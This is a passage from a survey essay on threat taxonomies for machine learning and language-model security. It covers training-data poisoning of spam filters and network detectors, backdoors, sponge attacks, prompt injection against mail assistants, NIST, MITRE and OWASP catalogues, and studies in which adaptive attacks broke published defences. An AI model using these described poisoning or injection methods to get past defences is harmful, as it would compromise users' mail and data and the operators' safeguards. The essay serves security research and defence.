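Here *N*ₛ and *N*ₕ are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and *N*ₛ(*w*) and *N*ₕ(*w*) are the numbers of each that contain the word. The filter moves the scores of rarely seen words towards a preset value, then combines the most significant scores into one score for the whole message. By default, it labels the message as spam if that score is above 0.9, and as "unsure" if it is between 0.15 and 0.9.

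An invented example shows why a small number of messages can do so much damage. Take a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, in which an uncommon word occurs in four legitimate messages and no spam. Its raw score is 0. After training on 101 more spam messages that all contain the word, its score is

(5,000 × 101) / (5,000 × 101 + 5,101 × 4) ≈ 0.96.

The score of a common word that occurs in 2,500 legitimate and 500 spam messages rises only from 0.17 to 0.19. Huang and colleagues explain that the next message will probably contain several uncommon words, even though any particular one is unlikely to appear. An attacker whose messages include a large vocabulary can therefore disrupt the filtering of most legitimate mail while knowing only what language it is in.

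Nelson and colleagues tested this on training sets of up to 10,000 messages from a public collection of 92,189. One version of the attack used an English dictionary of 98,568 words, and another used the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet postings. With 101 attack messages, or 1% of the training set, the filter became so inaccurate that most users would gain nothing by keeping it. The Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and misspellings that people write but a dictionary lacks.

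The figure of 1% somewhat understates how much text the attacker had to send, as Nelson and colleagues point out, because each message was enormous. By the time attack messages made up 2% of the total, those in the dictionary version contained seven times as many words as all the original mail. An administrator who checked the size of incoming messages would surely have noticed something.

They also tried to block a specific message, such as a competitor's bid. With 300 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who could guess 30% of the words in the target changed its classification in 60% of cases. A well-informed attacker could remove the target from the inbox 90% of the time. The experiment had 20 targets, so each accounts for five percentage points.

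This is the clearest case of a taxonomy leading to an attack. The Berkeley researchers had published the taxonomy's cells two years earlier, set them out again before describing the attack, and later wrote that the taxonomy had motivated them. That is much better evidence than a later author using the taxonomy to classify someone else's attack.

However, Barreno and colleagues list two earlier attacks in this cell, both causative availability attacks from 2006, by Newsome and colleagues and by Chung and Mok, on programs that learn to recognise malicious traffic or code. The theory goes back to at least 1993, when Kearns and Li proved that someone who controls a fraction *β* of the training examples can, in general, stop a learner from reaching an error rate of *ε* if *β* ≥ *ε*/(1 + *ε*). For an error rate of 5%, that is about 4.8% of the examples. The taxonomy seems to have been useful in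 leading the group to a threat that spam researchers had neglected, but other people had already thought of it.

The taxonomy also gave no basis for choosing a particular causative cell. Huang and colleagues give a practical reason for targeting availability. It is fairly easy to get people to mark a strange message as spam but hard to get them to mark spam as legitimate, so an integrity attack that depended on the second mistake seemed unrealistic. They add that web-based mail is different because spammers can open accounts there and deliberately mislabel messages.

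Another detector looked for abnormal traffic in a large network. It learned from unlabelled data, so poisoning could serve either goal, and the group chose an integrity attack. The attacker added junk traffic during training so that the detector would later overlook a denial-of-service attack. An attacker who knew the current traffic on the link he was using could raise average traffic by 10% and increase the share of attacks the detector missed from 3.67% to 28%. A more patient attacker could start with less junk and add more every week, so that each retraining made the next increase look normal.

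The causative cells also suggested a place for a defence, the point where messages enter the training set. The group trained a filter with and without each new message and discarded any message that made the filter noticeably less accurate on a separate test set. This screening rejected every dictionary-attack message. On a set of 1,000 messages, it lowered the filter's accuracy on legitimate mail from 98% to 95% and raised its accuracy on spam from 80% to 87%. Because the screening judges messages by their effect on the filter, it doesn't need a list of the word collections that attackers might use. An attack on a single future message should be harder to catch, since that message probably isn't in the test set.

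### Where the later discoveries go

Finding a cell for a later attack is weak evidence that anyone foresaw it. Every possible attack fits somewhere on the influence axis, so we learn nothing from placing five more there. It is more informative to check whether the original definition of the violation covers the harm, and whether anyone described the attack before someone demonstrated it. The years in the table are when a well-known early paper on each attack appeared.

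| Attack | Year | Cell | Does the 2006 wording cover it? | What the Berkeley researchers had already described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples in deep networks | 2013 | Exploratory integrity | Only when the model is a filter | Evasion of simpler filters |
| Model extraction | 2016 | Exploratory, with no violation to match | No | Reverse engineering as a step towards evasion |
| Membership inference | 2016 | Exploratory, with no violation to match | No | Probing a model for its training data (2011) |
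| Backdoors in deep networks | 2017 | Causative integrity | Partly | A game in which the attacker corrupts both training data and later inputs |
| Energy-latency attacks | 2020 | Exploratory availability | No | Overloading a slow image filter (2010) |

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered for evasion, often too slightly for a person to notice. Evasion was the most thoroughly studied threat in the scheme, but the 2006 definition of an integrity attack requires an intrusion that the system takes for normal. NIST's current taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), mentions altered stop signs that a model takes for speed-limit signs, and neither sign is an intrusion. The Berkeley researchers knew about the gap and limited their analysis to two labels, leaving the general case for later and remarking that it was not straightforward.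 Vassilev and colleagues' definition of an integrity violation does cover the road signs, because it requires only that an attacker force a system to perform badly against its intended objectives and produce the predictions the attacker wants.

Backdoors fit the causative game better than the 2006 definition of "causative". A backdoor's trigger has to appear both in training and in a later input, and the game has allowed the attacker to control both since 2010. According to Vassilev and colleagues, no other attack in the literature needs control over both. In one attack by Newsome and colleagues, which was nearly a backdoor in reverse, the attacker put meaningless features into the malicious examples that a detector learned from, then left them out of the real attack, so the detector failed to recognise it. A backdoor can also enter through the training software or a ready-made model offered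 for download. The 2006 definition mentions only influence over training data, and the victim's training data may be clean in both of these cases.

Model extraction means querying a model to learn its parameters or copy it. In 2005, before the taxonomy existed, Lowd and Meek published an algorithm for reverse-engineering a filter through queries. Barreno and colleagues classified it as an exploratory integrity attack because its purpose was to find messages that the filter would pass. If a competitor used nearly the same technique to avoid paying for a model of its own, no harmful item would get through and no service would stop, so the attack would fit none of the taxonomy's violation categories.

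An energy-latency attack, also called a sponge attack, uses inputs that make a model consume far more time or electricity than usual. The attacker only needs to be able to send queries, and the model may still answer all of them correctly, whereas the 2006 definition of availability attacks requires errors. The 2010 definition, "denial of service, usually via false positives", can include sponge attacks because "usually" allows for other causes. A year later, Huang and colleagues again defined availability attacks by errors. Vassilev and colleagues now speak of disrupting "timely and reliable access" to a system's services, which a sponge attack can do. But even that definition fits badly if the attack only raises the owner's electricity bill while everyone else gets prompt answers.

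The sponge attack is also the best candidate for a real prediction. About ten years earlier, in 2010, Barreno and colleagues observed that spam filters which examine images take much longer than those which read text. They suggested that an attacker could delay or even block mail by sending many messages with images, which is an exploratory availability attack on a learning component. But their attacker relied mainly on the number of messages, whereas sponge attackers look for individual inputs that require unusually heavy computation. Denial of service by overloading a slow component was also familiar from ordinary computer security. And describing an attack in advance is different from leading somebody to it, as the taxonomy apparently did with the SpamBayes attack.

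The labels "availability" and "integrity" have lasted from 2006 to 2025 partly because their meanings widened. "Integrity", for example, now covers errors unrelated to filters. A reader who sees the same words in the 2006 and 2025 documents might wrongly conclude that the categories had stayed the same.

### Private data and the case for a third violation

The 2006 paper had two kinds of violation, integrity and availability, and so did its long journal version of 2010. Huang and colleagues later added privacy violations as a third kind, writing that they "were not originally captured" in the 2006 paper.

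Disclosure of information was already a known threat in 2006. Saltzer and Schroeder's categories and STRIDE both included it. In 2003 Dinur and Nissim had shown that someone who receives accurate enough answers to statistical questions about a database can reconstruct almost all of it. Barreno and colleagues mention in passing that an attack might make a learner reveal information about its internal state, but none of the axes in their taxonomy has a value for such an attack.

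They probably left it out because they had systems such as spam filters and intrusion detectors in mind. These systems protect something else, and the 2010 paper derives its two violations from that job: attackers reaching the system's assets and attackers disrupting its normal operation. The paper does discuss keeping training data secret, but as a way to make the filter harder to fool, and it says little about the people whose mail is in the data. The omission becomes obvious once a hospital trains a model on patients' records, because the data is then itself an asset.

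Huang and colleagues quickly found attacks that fit the category they had added. An attacker with access to a released model might probe it for information about the training data, and one who controlled part of that data might manipulate the system into revealing the rest. They also described a brute-force version in which the attacker knows every record except one. The attacker simulates how the system would respond for each possible value of the missing record, then picks the value whose simulated responses are most like the real ones.

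Membership inference also depends on the traces that a single record leaves in a model's responses. It became a well-known attack on machine-learning models about five years after the privacy category was introduced. Other fields already knew about the threat, and Huang and colleagues drew on existing research into private data analysis that had defined the problem precisely.

Even the privacy category has since widened. Huang and colleagues define a privacy violation as one that compromises the secrecy or privacy of the system's users. Model extraction harms the model's owner, who may be a large company. Vassilev and colleagues still include a model's weights and architecture under "privacy", though they acknowledge that traditional security taxonomies more often use "confidentiality", which would describe model theft better.

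### Misuse by the model's own user

NIST's taxonomy also includes misuse enablement, an attacker objective that applies only to generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content). The attacker tries to get round technical restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use. For example, an employee who is allowed to use the company's mail assistant might get it to write a fraudulent letter that its developer had trained it to refuse. This harms whoever receives the letter, but it leaks no private mail, and the assistant still works for everyone else.

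A spam filter in 2006 offered little to misuse because it only produced a label. Misuse became a greater threat as models became able to write letters and computer programs, and as their owners wanted to prevent some of those uses. The early taxonomies' omission of misuse is therefore easier to excuse than their omission of privacy.

The older categories arguably had room for attacks that make a model comply with a forbidden request. Such a model performs badly against its owner's objectives, which is close to NIST's own definition of an integrity violation. The attack could also be called elevation of privilege, since the user gains something he has no right to. NIST's separate heading has a practical advantage over both. Under "integrity", the employee who wants a fraudulent letter would share a category with an outsider who corrupts the assistant's replies to customers. The company would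 need different ways to notice the two attacks, because the employee is pleased with the output and has no reason to report it. Vassilev and colleagues explain that methods for getting round restrictions are often similar across models and kinds of misuse, so they can classify these attacks without first deciding which uses are harmful.

### NIST AI 100-2

NIST AI 100-2, the taxonomy that contains all these additions, went through several versions. NIST (2019) issued a draft that October, and Oprea and Vassilev (2023) replaced it with a new draft in March 2023. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2024) completed that edition, and the current one followed in March 2025.

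The 2025 edition classifies an attack by five features: the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive systems, which assign labels or estimate quantities, the goals are availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. Generative systems have the same three plus misuse. The edition keeps the old influence axis but divides it into finer capabilities. For a generative system, these are control over training data, control over the model, the ability to send queries, and control over resources such as web pages or documents that the model reads while it works.

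The last of these matters for the mail assistant, because someone who isn't its user can control some of what it reads by sending it a message. Vassilev and colleagues call planting instructions in such material indirect prompt injection, and distinguish it from direct prompting, in which the attacker is the user. Both would be exploratory in the 2006 scheme, because neither touches the training data. That classification would be accurate, but it wouldn't distinguish an attack by an outsider from one by an employee who uses the assistant.

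An index at the front of the document lists attacks under the goals they serve. For generative systems, prompt injection appears under all four goals, and indirect prompt injection has separate entries under availability, integrity and privacy. Vassilev and colleagues repeat entries on purpose, as Shirey did with malicious logic. Adding prompt injection required new entries under existing headings, but it is harder to say whether it was also a new threat.

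The index's first four headings describe attackers' goals, but the fifth, "supply chain attacks", describes a route into a system through the data, software or ready-made models that other people provide. An attacker may use this route to hide a backdoor in a free model in order to steal mail, falsify answers or make the system useless. One attack can therefore belong under two headings at the same level, and a company that counted its incidents by heading might count the same tampered model twice.

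The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is inconsistent in how it numbers attacks that appear in more than one category. Among attacks on predictive systems, model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model itself, has three different identifiers, one each under availability, integrity and supply chain. Clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts training examples without controlling their labels, appears under two goals with the same identifier. Some of this may be accidental. In June 2025 NIST reported on the taxonomy's web page that the index page for predictive attacks contained an error, which it would correct in a later revision.

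The heading is still useful because a security team can check the origin of every model it downloads without knowing what a saboteur might want. It is reasonable to organise defences by attack route, as long as nobody counts routes and attackers' goals in the same total.

*AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025), a set of slides from that spring, describes the document as "maintained annually" and leaves the year of the next edition blank. NIST's page for the March 2025 edition names no successor, and the entry in OECD's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), last updated in May 2026, still describes that edition. The annual schedule had therefore slipped by May 2026, even though researchers had kept publishing attacks. The later attacks may have fit well under the existing headings, or revising a document of this size may just take longer than a year.

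## Have threat categories stayed stable as published attacks multiplied?

Researchers have published attacks on language models much faster than anyone has revised the categories for them. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, collected 932 papers on the subject. Of these, 42 papers from the second half of 2023 described an attack on a finished model, compared with 259 from the first hundred days of 2026. They sorted the attacks into a grid whose rows come from STRIDE, and nearly all fitted. But they drew the grid in 2026, when they already had the attacks in front of them. Public catalogues with recorded revisions are a better test of whether categories last, and their record is mixed.

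### From 6,366 mentions to 2,521 attacks

The papers came from a public database kept by Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing language models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read each paper, listed every specific attack in it, and noted whether the paper claimed the attack as its own. The study covers only attacks on a model in use, so it leaves out the 414 types of training-stage attack that Gemini also found.

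Merging duplicates reduced 6,366 mentions of attacks in 863 papers to 2,521 distinct attacks. Much of the duplication came from inconsistent names. GCG, a method that automatically searches for character strings that stop a model from refusing, appears under 29 names in 376 papers.

Iyer and colleagues then matched the distinct attacks to "leaves", the final entries of a taxonomy. Simple name-matching handled about 5% of them, and Gemini either assigned each of the rest to a leaf or reported that none fit. Of the 507 leaves, 401 contain at least one attack from the corpus. Iyer and colleagues wrote the other 106 themselves, although no paper in the corpus mentioned them. One covers instructions planted in calendar invitations, an obvious way to attack a mail assistant. Including such entries follows from the durability argument, but it is unclear how many of the 106 are real predictions,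 because the paper describes them in one place as documented elsewhere or derivable by reasoning about threats, and in another simply as documented.

Two experts checked 200 of Gemini's classifications and found 92% correct. Most errors put an attack in the right branch but on the wrong leaf. The accuracy figure depends on how strict the reviewer is. When the two experts separately coded 115 attacks, one accepted 92% of Gemini's choices and the other accepted 72%. The stricter expert usually disagreed because they wanted a more specific leaf.

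Agreement was higher on broad categories than on narrow ones. When Claude Opus 4.6 sorted the same 200 attacks, it chose the same leaf as Gemini for 63% of them, the same cell of the grid for 80.5% and the same row for 94.5%. Some of this increase is automatic, because there are 507 leaves and only four rows. But the two experts also agreed more on cells than on leaves according to a statistic that corrects for chance (0.84 against 0.70).

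### Four targets and six techniques

The grid's rows are the attacker's targets. Safety bypass means getting a model to produce harmful output, and the study equates it with tampering in STRIDE. Tool hijacking means getting the model to take an unauthorised action, which the study equates with elevation of privilege. Information exfiltration corresponds to information disclosure, and service disruption to denial of service.

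Each column contains the techniques that bypass one kind of defence. Instructional attacks override the model's ranking of whose instructions take priority, persuasion defeats its safety training, and obfuscation defeats input filters. Cross-modal attacks use images or sound to avoid text-only safeguards. Indirect injection exploits the model's failure to distinguish outside data from instructions, and the last column covers interference with the model's internal workings. The numbers below are counts of leaves.

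| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass | 78 | 108 | 125 | 53 | empty | 13 | 377 |
| Tool hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 | empty | 68 |
| Information exfiltration | 10 | 8 | 4 | empty | empty | 13 | 35 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | empty | 4 | 7 | 27 |

Iyer and colleagues attribute three of the five empty cells (exfiltration by indirect injection, cross-modal service disruption, and hijacking through model internals) to gaps in the corpus. They argue that attacks in the other two cells would require defeating two defences at once.

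The empty cell for exfiltration by indirect injection is strange, because it would cover a planted message that makes a mail assistant leak private mail. The paper's introduction lists exfiltration among the consequences of planted instructions, and two of the test suites it examines include such attacks. The cell is probably empty because the paper puts any attack that works through an action, such as calling a tool or forwarding mail, in the hijacking row. The corpus also contains cross-modal service disruption, in which altered video makes a model generate over 200 times as much text, but the paper put it in neighbouring cells. An empty cell is therefore poor evidence that nobody has tried the attack, and a company worried about its mail would need to read both the exfiltration and hijacking rows.

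### What the 18% measures

According to the study, about 18% of newly reported attacks "genuinely extend the taxonomy". That figure is 1,173 claims of novelty divided by all 6,366 mentions, including those where a paper only discusses someone else's attack. A paper that introduced one attack and compared it with four old ones would score 20%, even if all five belonged on the same leaf of the taxonomy. The figure therefore measures how often papers present an attack as their own, and is weak evidence of how often an attack needs a new category. It fell from 26.9% in late 2023 to 14.7% in late 2024, then rose to 20.4% in early 2026.

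Gemini could not match 161 of the 2,521 attacks to a leaf of the taxonomy. Iyer and colleagues reviewed these by hand and dropped them, mostly because they were umbrella terms, training-stage methods or otherwise outside the study's scope. About eight were borderline. They added only two leaves after the sorting, although 1,133 of the 2,521 attacks were new according to the papers that introduced them.

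This evidence of stability is weaker than it looks because some of the leaves are very broad. Sixty leaves each hold ten or more different techniques, and the one for altered images holds 126. The study recommends splitting the largest, which would add leaves within existing cells without changing the grid.

Researchers' attention shifted considerably between threat categories. Safety bypass fell from 92% of distinct attacks in late 2023 to 74% in early 2026, while tool hijacking rose from 5% to 16%. A company that had set its testing budget by the 2023 proportions would have spent almost all of it on harmful text and very little on tool hijacking, such as attacks on an assistant that can send mail.

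### Six cells out of 24

Iyer and colleagues used the grid to check three standard benchmarks. HarmBench, which has 18 attack methods and 510 harmful behaviours, covers four cells of the safety-bypass row, two of them only partly. InjecAgent (1,054 cases) and AgentDojo (629) both test planted instructions, for hijacking and for exfiltration. Together the three cover at most 6 of the 24 cells, and three more benchmarks added none. HarmBench shares no cells with the other two, but InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells, contrary to the study's claim that the three have no cells in common.

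The 25% figure weights every cell equally, but the six covered cells contain 409 of the 507 leaves, about 81%. The study fairly objects that leaf counts measure what researchers find interesting rather than what is dangerous, but equal weights don't measure danger either. For example, hijacking an assistant through its internals requires access that few outsiders have.

The more convincing result is that no benchmark tests anything in the service-disruption row. In published experiments that the study cites, one attack made reasoning models generate up to 46 times as many tokens (units of text a model processes) while their answers stayed correct. Another reduced a service to 1% of its capacity with five requests a minute. The benchmarks examine only what a model outputs, so they would miss both. Saltzer and Schroeder already had a category for denial of use in 1975, and applying it here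 exposed a gap in the new benchmarks.

### A grid fitted to its corpus

None of this shows that the four rows have lasted. Iyer and colleagues chose the rows and columns to cover their corpus completely and without overlap, then applied them retrospectively to papers from 2023. A real test would have required fixing the grid in 2023 and checking whether later papers fit it.

STRIDE is old enough for such a test, but not all of its headings carried over. The study drops spoofing and repudiation on the grounds that they do not apply to attacks on a model in use. That is doubtful for spoofing, since a stranger can write to a mail assistant under the manager's name. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) includes the impersonation of users and AI agents under one of its main headings. "Tampering" fits only if its meaning is broadened. In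 1999 it meant changing data without authority, but getting a model to write something harmful need not change any stored data. The other three of the six original headings fit comfortably.

In 13 papers that an expert checked, Gemini missed 9 of 85 attacks, all of them lesser known. Obscure attacks are the most likely to fit a taxonomy poorly, so these errors matter more here than their number suggests. The database also contains only 8 of 26 relevant papers that another survey cited, although other papers in it described the techniques from the missing 18. All four authors work for Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor with a commercial interest in gaps in testing. They have released their data and code, so others can check the sorting.

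### Tactics and techniques in ATT&CK and ATLAS

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, has publicly revised two catalogues as attacks accumulated. ATT&CK describes how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks, and ATLAS does the same for attacks on AI systems. Both have a column for each tactic, which is an attacker's goal at one stage of an operation, such as stealing passwords. Each column lists techniques for reaching that goal, many of which have sub-techniques. Tactics ought to outlast techniques because they don't depend on particular methods, but they aren't quite threat categories, since some, such as reconnaissance, harm nobody by themselves.

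MITRE (2021) launched ATLAS with 16 tactics, 14 of them imported from ATT&CK. The midpoint for ATLAS below comes from MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and the latest ATLAS figures, which are approximate, come from CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* The ATT&CK figures are for its Enterprise section. They come from MITRE's *Updates* (2025) for October 2025, *Updates* (2026) for April and *Updates* (2026) for October.

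| Catalogue | Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 |
| ATLAS | September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 |
| ATLAS | May 2026 | 16 | about 101 | about 69 |
| ATT&CK | October 2025 | 14 | 216 | 475 |
| ATT&CK | April 2026 | 15 | 222 | 475 |
| ATT&CK | October 2026 | 15 | 227 | 479 |

ATLAS's upper level, its tactics, changed far more slowly than its techniques. Over five years the number of techniques more than tripled, while the number of tactics ended where it began. That number changed in between, so MITRE must have added at least one tactic and removed at least one. The addition came with many new techniques. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists 16 tactics and 84 techniques in the November 2025 release, 18 more techniques than in September.

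Fourteen of the 16 ATLAS tactics in 2026 come from ATT&CK, as they did at launch. That is better evidence of stability than a taxonomy drawn up after the attacks, because MITRE adopted these attacker goals before companies were connecting language models to their mailboxes. In September 2025, for instance, it added a technique called "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation", which covers a mail assistant that an attacker tricks into sending data out. The technique was new, but ATLAS already listed exfiltration as a goal.

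ATT&CK, the older framework, had no column for the other two tactics. One is gaining access to a model, which can mean anything from sending it queries to holding its parameters. The other is preparing an attack on it, for example by training a copy to practise on.

Some of the growth in techniques comes from MITRE catching up with earlier research, since 30 was a small number even for 2021. The count also mixes different kinds of evidence. Since September 2025, MITRE has labelled each technique as feasible (shown to work in research), demonstrated (shown on a realistic system) or realised (used by an attacker in a real incident). A rising total therefore doesn't mean criminals are using more techniques.

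### The year ATT&CK split a tactic

ATT&CK showed the opposite pattern in the year to October 2026. The number of tactics rose from 14 to 15, about 7%, while techniques rose by 5% and sub-techniques by less than 1%. The number of tactics looks steadier over a longer period. ATT&CK had at least 14 when ATLAS borrowed from it in 2021, and it had 14 in October 2025.

The additional tactic appeared in April 2026, when MITRE split "Defense Evasion" in two. "Stealth" covers intruders who hide among normal activity while the security tools keep running, and "Defense Impairment" covers intruders who disable those tools or alter their logs. According to the security company SCYTHE, the combined category had made it harder for defenders to set priorities. Intruders had been doing both for years, so the split reflects a change in how analysts wanted to use the category more than any new attack.

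The split created a lot of work for users. SCYTHE notes that they now have to update every detection rule, report and coverage map that refers to Defense Evasion so that it points to one of the two new tactics. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* adds that MITRE merged some techniques, renumbered others and placed some under both new tactics. MITRE published a conversion table to help. Adding a dozen new techniques would probably have caused less work. ATLAS still had Defense Evasion in its May release, so for a time at least, the two catalogues no longer shared all the goals they were meant to share.

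Attack techniques don't always go away when they are retired from a catalogue. In October 2025, MITRE restored a technique for abusing phones' accessibility features, which it had last listed in version 6 of ATT&CK. A year later, it restored one for delivering malicious apps, last listed in version 11.

### What neither level recorded

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested ATT&CK on attackers who used AI. It selected the 832 accounts it knew enough about to assess from those it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched their activity to ATT&CK's entries. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports that the number of techniques attackers used was a poor guide to their skill. The least skilled used about 16 and the most skilled about 20, because the model could supply the expertise.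 The stage of the attack at which they used AI was often more informative. Most of the accounts, 560, used it to write malware, while only 54 used it to move deeper into a network they had already broken into. ATT&CK's tactics roughly correspond to these stages, so in this respect they were more useful than the techniques listed under them.

Anthropic also concluded that ATT&CK does not fully capture what makes these attackers dangerous. El lado del mal's *Anthropic LLM ATT&CK Navigator* (2026) explains that ATT&CK has no identifiers for actions an AI system takes on its own, such as deciding during an attack where to go next. This kind of autonomy is neither a goal nor a method, so new tactics or techniques would not describe it well. El lado del mal suggests expanding ATLAS to fill the gap, although ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems and these attackers were using AI against ordinary networks.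 In October 2026, MITRE added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques to ATT&CK but left the number of tactics at 15.

### OWASP, Cisco and the effect of breadth

OWASP, an international organisation best known for its list of the ten most serious web application security risks, publishes a similar Top 10 for language-model applications and another for AI agents. Because each list has a fixed length, the number of entries can't show whether the categories are stable. A new risk has to displace or merge with an old one unless it goes on another list. The entries are also of different kinds. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) names four from the 2025 edition for language models. Prompt injection is a family of techniques, sensitive information disclosure is a threat, and supply chain vulnerabilities are a route into the system. System prompt leakage is a special case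 of sensitive information disclosure, in which the model reveals its developer's instructions. An analyst would expect "sensitive information disclosure" to outlast "system prompt leakage", which matters only while developers put things worth hiding in those instructions.

Cisco's taxonomy of December 2025 separates the levels more carefully. Chang and colleagues list 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. They don't count the procedures below these, which are the specific instructions and tools an attacker uses, because there are too many and they change too quickly. This practitioners' judgement supports the durability argument, though it's too early to tell from a first release whether the 19 objectives will last. NIST uses three or four goals for a similar subject, so the number of top-level categories depends heavily on who draws up the taxonomy. Cisco sells security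 products, and its comparison of frameworks gives its own full marks on all seven criteria and no other framework full marks on more than one.

Comparing 16 tactics with a hundred techniques also doesn't show whether tactics change slowly because they describe goals or simply because they are few and broad. Kiribuchi and colleagues, at Japan's AI Safety Institute, sort attacks by method because they found that sorting by goal, as NIST does, meant describing the same attacks repeatedly. They need only eleven types, including evasion, model extraction and prompt injection. The term "evasion" has been in use for well over a decade, and it may last as long as a goal category such as "integrity".

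A fair test would compare broad categories of method with equally broad categories of goal over the same years. Iyer and colleagues' grid comes closest, because it sorts every attack by both technique and target. Its six technique columns covered the attacks of 2023 to 2026 as completely as its four target rows did, which suggests that much of the stability of threat categories comes from their breadth.

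## What happens when a defence targets the threat rather than known attacks?

A company can defend its mail assistant against the attacks it has heard of, or it can limit what anyone can achieve by sending the assistant a message. Researchers have broken nearly all the defences built around known attacks that they have carefully tested. Defences that cover a whole class of attacks have done better against that class, but they usually make a system less useful and give little protection against other attacks. The evidence comes mainly from image classifiers and agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as a mailbox or a calendar.

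### Image classifiers, 2018 to 2020

The usual way to create an adversarial example is to follow the model's gradient, which shows how the output would respond to a small change in each pixel. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference that year, all claimed to work even against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on making the gradient useless. Images that would fool the model still existed, but the standard attacks could no longer find them. Athalye and colleagues developed attacks that got round this, breaking six of the seven completely and the other partially.

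They also described characteristic signs of a defence that works this way. Other researchers turned five of these signs into a checklist and treated a defence as sound if it showed none of them. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that a defence can pass the checklist and still be weak because the signs don't cover every case, which is also the problem with relying on a list of attacks.

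By 2020 many designers were testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry (2020) broke thirteen published defences even though the designers had all attempted such tests. This shows that a designer's own adaptive attack may be too weak to find the flaw. The result doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field, because Tramèr and his colleagues chose the thirteen defences as teaching examples.

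### Twelve language-model defences

Researchers working on language models then repeated the mistake. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out that many designers tested their defences on fixed sets of malicious prompts from earlier papers. The team tested twelve defences with adaptive attacks. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a model past its developer's restrictions. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

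| What the defence does | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds to or repeats the model's instructions | Spotlighting | above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | StruQ | every case tried |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% each |
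| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks for a signal that the attacker isn't supposed to know | Data Sentinel | every case tried |
| | MELON | 95% |

The AgentDojo benchmark's built-in attacks had succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a 2% attack success rate on the same benchmark.

Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference to how designers use the test sets. Designers often build a defence with the help of known attacks, then test it on similar ones. In most of machine learning, a system that fits familiar cases too closely still does reasonably well because many future cases resemble them, but an attacker deliberately looks for a case that doesn't. The fixed sets are also small and predate the defence, so nothing in them exploits its particular weaknesses. Against MELON, the attack succeeded 76% of the time when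 the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

The attackers in these tests had plenty of computing power, and some could see how confident a detector was that their text was malicious. A stranger writing to the company's mail assistant would not normally know that. Nasr and colleagues also chose the most promising attack for each defence and used different benchmarks, so the table is not a fair ranking of the defences. However, the more than 500 people who took part in a public competition had less information and did even better. Together they broke every scenario in a selected group, while an automated search broke 69%.

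Later studies also find that fixed tests mislead, but they differ on how much. *PIArena* (2026), which describes a platform for testing defences, reports that defences which do well on one benchmark often fail on others. On one small open model in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the strongest fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time on average across the defences, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. On another model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The adaptive attacks succeeded at most 50% of the time against a group of defences that included PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, well below Nasr and colleagues' figures for the same three. A measured success rate is only the best that the testers managed, so the lower figures don't refute the higher ones.

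### Stronger models and stronger attackers

Developers have since trained their models to resist prompt injection much better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. Attacks that people devised in a public competition now succeed against recent Gemini models less than 1% of the time.

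Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, therefore built a stronger attacker from 16 AI agents that share what they learn. They gave it 100 scenarios and up to 320 attempts at each. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust of the seven models they tested, resisted in 66 scenarios, and none of the others resisted in more than 10. When the attacker had only 150 attempts per scenario, Argon resisted in 87. But when weaker Gemini models ran the attack with the same 150 attempts, Argon resisted in at least 99% of scenarios. A developer who had tested Argon only against those weaker attackers could reasonably have concluded that the problem was solved.

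These scenarios measure how readily a model obeys planted text more than how much harm an attack could do. The attacker's goal was a harmless but irrelevant action, such as recording somebody's blood pressure when the user had asked to book a tutor. A model might do that and still refuse to forward private mail. Kurakin and colleagues also turned off Google's protections around the Gemini models. In a smaller test of Gemini 3.6 Flash with those protections on, their attack succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

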